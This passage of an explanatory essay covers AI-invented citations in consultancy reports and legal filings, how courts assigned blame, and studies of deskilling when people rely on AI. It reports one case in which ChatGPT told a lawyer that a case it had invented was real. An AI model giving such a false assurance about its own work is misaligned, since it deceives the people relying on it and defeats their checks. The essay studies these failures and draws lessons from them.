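Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Australian Department of Finance (2025) later released. It analysed the code with ChatGPT-based tools that the client had approved and hosted. Just before delivery, the team also used ChatGPT and Deloitte's own MyAssist, which ran on the older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It used them to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Jacobs, in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, traces the false references to the approved code tools, but the client read Deloitte's letter as blaming the last-minute use of ChatGPT and MyAssist.

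Even a task that sounds clerical, such as completing a citation, can introduce errors when a language model does it. If a draft footnote gives only "Crawford, rule of law, 2021", a human assistant would look up the book, but a model that doesn't look it up writes a plausible title in perfect citation style. Deloitte says it gave the tools its complete source list. Either that list was wrong or the tools didn't follow it, and the later review caught only some of the errors.

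At least one fault went beyond formatting. The report cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support principles of software design. According to the journalist who first asked Deloitte about it, the real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Anyone who looked in the journal would have found an article by Carney in that issue, but would have had to read it to see the problem.

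In the corrected version, Deloitte replaced single false references with five or more real ones. Rudge told reporters this showed that the original claims could not have been based on any particular source, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. If the tools had merely garbled good citations, Deloitte would only have needed to restore them, though a careful editor might also add sources to a sound claim.

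### What the firm conceded

Deloitte's account of its checking changed within six weeks. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies but missed some errors. In a letter of 14 October signed by its chief executive, Deloitte (2025) apologised and took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm needs a better check if staff did the prescribed one and still missed errors, but it needs to enforce the existing check if they skipped it.

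In correspondence released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised at once for badly transcribed citations but had never told the department, its client, that AI caused them. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee, and it agreed.

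Checking the references would have cost much less than the refund. The original list had 141 entries, so at ten minutes each, looking them all up would have taken less than 24 hours. The refund alone comes to more than A$4,000 for each of those hours.

Deloitte and the department maintain that the errors did not affect the findings or recommendations. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed and inexpert method. The department had approved the use of AI on the code, but readers of the first published version had no way to know that. The department published a corrected report in October 2025 and corrected it again on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). In the public copies of Deloitte's September letters, officials have blacked out the signing partners' names.

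### A motion from a firm with checking rules

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. The firm represented the people winding up Prince Global Holdings, a company whose founder faces fraud charges. The motion asked the judge to grant relief *ex parte*, meaning before hearing the other side. A judge who does so relies on the filing more heavily than usual.

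Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that the firm's motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed earlier decisions and cited a case that did not exist. The firm requires lawyers to verify anything an AI produces, but somebody ignored its rules and a second review also missed the false citations, according to CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing*. Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found them.

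Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, learned of the errors a week after the filing, according to Above the Law (2026), which also notes that the firm advises OpenAI on the safe use of AI. He phoned Boies Schiller to apologise and wrote to the judge on Saturday 18 April. He enclosed a list of the errors and told the court that the firm had rechecked all its other filings in the matter, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The firm filed a corrected motion but did not name the AI program or the lawyers responsible.

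The press reports from April mention no sanction. A firm can avoid one by admitting its error quickly. In Oregon in 2025, a firm that had cited two invented cases soon admitted it, took steps that satisfied the court and was not punished, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

### From a chatbot to a sanction

A patent dispute between Lexos and the retailer Overstock shows more clearly how such a citation reaches a judge. One of Lexos's lawyers asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported his argument. It gave him four, and he put three into his draft, meaning to check them later, but never did. He then added more citations from ChatGPT without checking those either. He told the court that two close relatives had been in hospital at the time and died soon afterwards.

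A team of lawyers filed a brief under their names that cited cases invented by AI. In December 2025 the judge ordered them to explain themselves, and she later sanctioned four of them, as Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports. The drafter had planned to check the brief but lost track of this during a family crisis. His colleagues could have caught the mistake by trying to look up any of the invented cases.

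### How many cases there are

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions in which someone relied on material that AI invented. The list held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal software.

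The list covers only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, so it omits errors that the opponent misses or that the two sides quietly correct. Charlotin warns that there are more false citations than he tracks, in a note reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Some entries also rest on inference. For one January 2026 case, Charlotin gives the AI tool only as "Implied".

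The count has tripled in ten months. More people may be using AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, so the count could triple without lawyers becoming three times as careless. To calculate an error rate, researchers would also need to know how many filings AI helped to write, and no court collects that number systematically.

### Questioning the person who prepared it

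In a law firm or a consultancy, one person usually prepares the work, a more senior person reviews it, and both answer for it. If a partner doubts a case in a junior's draft and asks where it came from, the junior can show the page in the database or admit to copying the citation from an old brief. The partner learns something from either answer, because the junior remembers what happened and would risk a career by lying.

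The partner can ask a model the same question and will get a fluent reply. But the model generates that reply the same way it generated the citation, and the reply is not a record of what it did. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a decision it had made up was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in the main legal databases.

A tamper-proof log would at least show whether the agent ever opened the source, but it creates no incentive for care. A court can fine a lawyer or end their career, but it can't penalize ChatGPT in any comparable way.

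People can give false answers as well. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a decision about a lawyer who told a court that AI had played no part in a motion. She had also filed another faulty brief after learning of the errors in the first. Unlike a model, she could be questioned under threat of punishment, and she eventually admitted knowing that someone had used AI for the motion.

When juniors prepared the drafts, partners did not ask about every citation. They knew that a junior might misread a case but would hardly ever make one up, so a review for sense and style was usually enough. The same review does not catch invented cases in a draft prepared by a model, which may be why the second reader at Sullivan & Cromwell noticed nothing.

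### Should the signer bear all of it?

Courts mostly hold the person who signed responsible. In December 2025 a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations. The judges reasoned that it didn't matter whether he had used AI, because "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse*, 2025).

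There is a good practical argument for holding the signer responsible. The signer is the last person who can stop an error, and looking up a case takes minutes. If lawyers could blame the software, they would have less reason to look. Judges and opponents would then have to check everything, which would also cost money.

The best objection to making the signer responsible is that other people can still bear the loss. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer kept filing false citations even after the court had told him to explain the earlier ones. In February 2026 the judge made him pay the other side's fees, but his client also lost the case because of his conduct when she entered a default judgment against it, as Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* describes.

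Taking full responsibility also means less when the work is harder to check. Schwartz could credibly take full responsibility for his physics paper because it was in his own speciality and he had spent two weeks checking it. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case exists, but might need days to discover that the model overlooked a better one. It is fair to punish a lawyer who skips the first check, but it would be hard to justify punishing one who misses the better case if a competent colleague would probably have missed it too.

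### Should the firm or the supplier share it?

A law firm chooses its tools, trains its staff and sets the deadlines, so it has a lot of influence over whether anybody checks a brief. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that it follows a reasonable inquiry, and the firm is normally jointly responsible if the lawyer breaks the rule.

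State courts have also punished firms. In June 2026 a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over false citations, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case, in which the court publicly reprimanded a lawyer and a firm and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 of their opponents' fees.

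Supervisors can be liable too. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined Lenden Webb $1,001, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed invented citations. Webb also had to send the order to every lawyer and paralegal in his firm. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes sanctions for poor supervision as apparently rare. Most sanctions have gone to the people who filed the brief.

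When two lawyers share responsibility for a brief, the drafter may check it less carefully because a colleague will check it again, and the colleague may assume that the drafter was careful. Joint responsibility avoids much of this problem if each lawyer can be held liable for the whole loss, not just half. A case like Sullivan & Cromwell's is still hard, because the firm had written a sensible rule and its own lawyers ignored it. A court would want to know whether the firm gave them time to follow the rule and ever tested whether they did.

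None of the penalties described here fell on the company that supplied the model. There is a case for holding suppliers responsible too, since they know more about their products' error rates than any customer does and can do more to lower them. Lawyers could reasonably expect fewer errors from the research tools they pay for. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that research tools built for lawyers gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before they answer.

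The supplier can argue that it doesn't know what the lawyer will file, while the lawyer knows the tool makes mistakes and can look up every case. This argument is persuasive for a general chatbot with a warning on the screen, but less so when the supplier has advertised its product as free of invented cases, because the customer then relied on a specific claim that the supplier could have tested. Responsibility is further complicated in the Deloitte review because the client had licensed and hosted the tools that analysed the code. If those tools had failed, the client would have been partly to blame for the faults in its own audit.

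### Signing without the power to check

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the person nearest the system takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

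A Delaware case comes close to this. Federal courts often require lawyers from elsewhere to work with "local counsel", a lawyer admitted in that court. The local counsel here said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its invented citations. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge held all three to the same duty but based the blame on what each could have done.

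Most of the lawyers on Charlotin's list could not easily call themselves scapegoats, because they had the citations in front of them and could have checked them in a database within minutes. The best reply to Elish's argument is that a signer who lacks the time to check can refuse to sign. This reply is stronger for a senior partner than for an employee who would miss a court deadline or annoy a manager by refusing. Whoever sets the deadline decides how much the signer can check, and therefore how large the loss from hidden errors can be before the work is no longer worth commissioning.

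Software companies face the same problem when they ask senior engineers to approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had begun requiring this approval for work by junior and mid-level engineers after a series of outages, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved code written by AI. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document and reported that a reference to AI-assisted changes in the first was missing from the second.

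Such a rule could take up most of a senior engineer's time. Suppose the engineer approves the work of eight juniors, each of whom proposes 44 changes a month, as developers did at the company studied by He and colleagues. If each change has 61 lines, which was the median there, reading them all at 200 lines an hour takes about 107 hours a month, or two-thirds of a full-time job. Unless the company takes other work away, the engineer will have to approve many changes without reading them fully, and will still be the one who approved them when something breaks.

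Amazon's explanation of its one AI-related incident also shows how easily a person can get the blame. An engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool, and Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and a "user error". But it also acknowledged that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have, and it updated its guidance.

### What the rules now require

The rules for lawyers mostly apply existing duties to AI. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association advised that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. It also told managers to set clear policies on AI. In 2026 one American state went further and amended its court rules to require verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This is a good rule for invented cases because a lawyer can follow it without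 knowing anything about AI, but it doesn't address real cases that a brief describes wrongly.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to Elish's concern. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their results and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties would probably not have covered either kind of work described here, since the Act's high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law but not AI that helps a lawyer write a brief or a consultant format footnotes.

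Governments that buy reports have changed their contracts. In an undated email, the Australian Department of Finance describes new standard documents for hiring consultants. A government body must now either consent to the use of AI or forbid it. If it consents, the consultant may use only approved systems and must check their output and keep detailed records of how it used them. The records are the most useful part, because a client who doubts a footnote can look up what happened. CKOM reports that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador now makes bidders declare any planned use of AI, and can audit that use, after false citations appeared in two reports.

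Disclosing the use of AI doesn't make the work correct. In 2026 Deloitte gave Western Australia a report on merging three universities and disclosed in it that AI had helped with research, summaries and proofreading. The report contained invented references, and one link still carried a tag from ChatGPT. It also added costs of A$514 million and A$145 million to get A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*. Nobody has established whether AI caused the arithmetic errors, but checking the sums with a calculator would have caught them. Deloitte again said that the conclusions were unaffected. The state demanded a full refund of A$166,000 and suspended the firm from most government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

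## What happens to the skill needed to judge

A signature protects readers only if the person who signs can recognise bad work, and most experts learned to do that by doing the work themselves. Schwartz, for example, drew on decades of similar calculations when he found the wrong formula in his model's paper. When a model does the work, experts may lose this skill and beginners may never acquire it. Both are deskilling, but evidence of one is only weak evidence of the other, because an expert may keep for years an ability that a newcomer in the same job would never develop. Losing the ability to do the work is much less serious if people can learn to judge it without learning to do it.

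### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for concern in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. It tends to fail in unusual conditions, which require more skill than ordinary ones. But people keep a skill by using it, and in ordinary conditions the machine now does the work that gave operators practice.

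Bainbridge added that the operators of her time relied on skills they had learned before automation, which the next generation would not have. A company might therefore have to spend most on training where its machines failed least often.

The finance manager with the cash forecast is in a similar position. If an agent handles every routine update, she gets only the awkward questions, such as which interest method an unusual loan agreement requires. A plant operator may have only minutes to act, while she can spend an evening with the agreement or ring a colleague. But no alarm goes off for a hidden error in a forecast, as it usually does for a failing plant, so she has to know that there is something to look up.

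Programmers' own reports support part of the argument. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they spent less effort reading documentation and stepping through code line by line in a debugger. They also lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported solving hard problems independently about as much as before. They seem to have lost some of the close contact with code that prepares people for those problems.

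In another survey, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge. Neither result measures anyone's skill, and neither does Vella and Blincoe's finding that most engineers spend less time writing code.

### Endoscopists without their detection aid

The best-known measurement of experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

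At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

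A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients may have differed in other ways, and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Shorter examinations during a busy winter could have caused some of the fall. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

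This fall probably happened because the doctors had begun to look less carefully. Bainbridge's mechanism, the loss of skill through disuse, explains it poorly. In the later period the doctors did 734 examinations with the software and 648 without it, so they still worked unaided almost half the time. People with 28 years' experience would be unlikely to forget how to find adenomas within three months on that schedule. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected overreliance.

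A Norwegian trial is the closest thing to a failed replication. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had the software and in 30.0% after the researchers took it away. For the six experienced doctors, the share went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

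The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a lapse in attention could have appeared in Poland and worn off in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial's margin of error is also wide enough to include a lasting fall of about five percentage points in that group.

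Both studies are poor guides to what happens when a model does a whole job. The detection software marks a spot, but the doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what to remove. Someone who commissions a forecast or a program does none of the equivalent work, and so loses far more practice than these doctors did. No comparable study has measured experts' unaided skill before and after a year of commissioning work from a model.

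### Programmers learning something new

Researchers can study beginners more quickly by giving people something unfamiliar to learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, mostly freelance or professional developers, who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

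The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz. The group without AI scored 4.15 points higher out of 27, or 15 percentage points, according to the paper, while Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives that group's average as 67%. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference too small to be significant. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

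The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. People without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn this skill.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
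|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

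The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. Asking questions may have helped, but the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or better prepared. Most rows also describe only a few people.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and participants were told to work as fast as they could. A programmer who needed Trio again the following week would get another chance to learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because a person who directs a chatbot at least has to think about what to ask.

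### When an agent edits the code

For an experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses in which each player takes two turns in a row. One group had an agent that edited their files and showed them each change for approval. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would later be asked questions about the code.

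Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained or what a section of code was for. The gap was at least as large as in the Trio experiment.

All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their programs, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but they had started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first programs were equally good, the agent group did worse. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one, because a student who produced an excellent program without an agent was probably already a strong programmer.

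In the agent group, students' prior knowledge predicted how well they understood their first program, but not how good the program was. A manager who looks only at finished programs would therefore struggle to tell which juniors could find faults in them. The students preferred the agent, even though they reported understanding less.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model already old by 2026. The students directed it, each sending about six prompts in a session of up to 50 minutes. Someone who commissions a nine-hour job sees far less of the code, so they would probably understand it even less, but this experiment can't show how much less.

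### Answers and hints

An older experiment showed that the design of an AI tutor affects how well students later do without it. About a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor that gave answers, a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints, or no AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the tutor that gave answers raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable drop in exam scores.

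Not every experiment has found harm. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unassisted scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that using AI lowered later unassisted scores, mostly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

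These results fit the pattern in the Trio experiment, but the same objection applies because people again chose what to ask for. The Turkish experiment is stronger on this point because the researchers decided who got answers and who got hints. Many studies in this area are also small. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, only 21% of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

### Managers, editors and conductors

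Many people are good judges of work they no longer do. An engineering manager may not have written a program for ten years, a newspaper editor may rarely report a story, and a conductor doesn't play during the concert. If Bainbridge's argument applied to every kind of judgement, these people would get steadily worse at their jobs, but there is no obvious sign that they do.

But most of them once did the work, or something close to it. Conductors usually trained on an instrument, and though few can play the oboe well, they know what it is like to hold a note in tune. Editors still rewrite sentences every day. These people are good evidence that an expert can stop doing the work and remain a competent judge, at least for a while, but they give little reason to think a beginner can become one without ever doing it. Their knowledge can also go out of date, as a finance director's would if she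 last built a forecast before the accounting rules changed.

Restaurant critics are a better test, since some have never worked in a kitchen. They learn by eating many meals and comparing their opinions with other people's. A critic can tell whether the chicken tastes good, but not whether the kitchen stored it safely. Similarly, a developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* had AI build a project with tools the developer didn't know, and could check what the project did but not its code. Experience of finished work may be enough to judge qualities that show in the product, but not errors that are hidden at first look.

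The two people at the top of the Trio table had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. They scored 86%, which is the best hint that people can understand work they didn't do themselves. But two people are too few to settle the matter, and both were already programmers.

Experts can gain little from a model that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 may have rejected its correct answers or prompted it poorly.

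None of these experiments compared learning to judge work with learning to do it. A firm could make that comparison with its own trainees. Half would build cash forecasts by hand for three months. The other half would spend the same hours reviewing forecasts with deliberate faults, and be told after each one what they had missed. Both groups would then review new forecasts with known faults. If the second group caught as many faults as the first, the firm could train its future reviewers without years of routine work.

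### Remedies and their results

The most obvious remedy is to keep practising without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or train on simulators. According to the essay in Social Europe, American regulators concluded in 2013 that pilots were losing skill to automation and asked airlines for more manual flying, but the essay gives no measured result. The Polish study suggests that unaided work alone may not be enough, since doctors who worked without AI almost half the time still found fewer adenomas. But they were doing ordinary work, without the feedback on what they had missed that deliberate practice would include.

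Practice without AI is also hard to enforce. In a pilot for the Trio experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter instructions, 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and use screen recordings to solve the problem.

Training people to be careful with AI has a weaker record. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors even though they had all been trained in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether the training helped a little or not at all. The Boston Consulting Group consultants who were trained to use GPT-4 also did worse on the brand case than those who had GPT-4 without the training.

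The evidence is better for AI feedback on a person's own attempt. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people, in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that the odds of a revision were about three times as high after specific instructions as after questions that only prompted reflection. Beginners often don't know what to do when asked to think again. The second trial measured revisions, which are weaker evidence than a test of skill.

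Balepur and colleagues propose that coding agents should discourage lazy prompts and write simpler code, because students who pasted in the task or accepted every edit understood less. They have not tested either change.

### Who pays for the practice

The earlier example of an eight-hour task gives a rough idea of what practice is worth. Commissioning and checking it cost 3.92 hours plus 0.06L, where L is the average loss from a hidden error in hours. Suppose an expert who only reviews declines from catching 80% of faulty results to catching 50%, while one who also does every fifth job by hand stays at 80%. The average cost per job is then

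with practice: 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (3.92 + 0.06L) = 4.74 + 0.048L

without practice: 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × (8 + L) = 3.2 + 0.15L

Practice adds about an hour and a half per job, but it still takes the least time overall if a hidden error wastes between about 17 and 68 hours. Below that range, skipping the check takes the least time, and above it, doing every job by hand does. The catch rates behind these figures are invented, but a firm could measure its own by planting known faults in finished work. Airport software does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into luggage scans to test whether screeners notice them.

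Training a junior is less attractive to the employer. A junior works more slowly than an expert, needs somebody to correct the result, and may take the skill to a competitor. Firms used to accept these drawbacks because they needed the junior's drafts anyway. When an agent produces the drafts, training becomes a separate expense with a return many years away. Fan cites economists who have modelled this problem, and early studies that found less junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. Those studies measure hiring, not skill, and firms may cut junior jobs for other reasons.

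A firm that still hires juniors can no longer judge their progress from the work they hand in. It could borrow Balepur and colleagues' method and ask a junior to explain a finished program, then change it without the agent.
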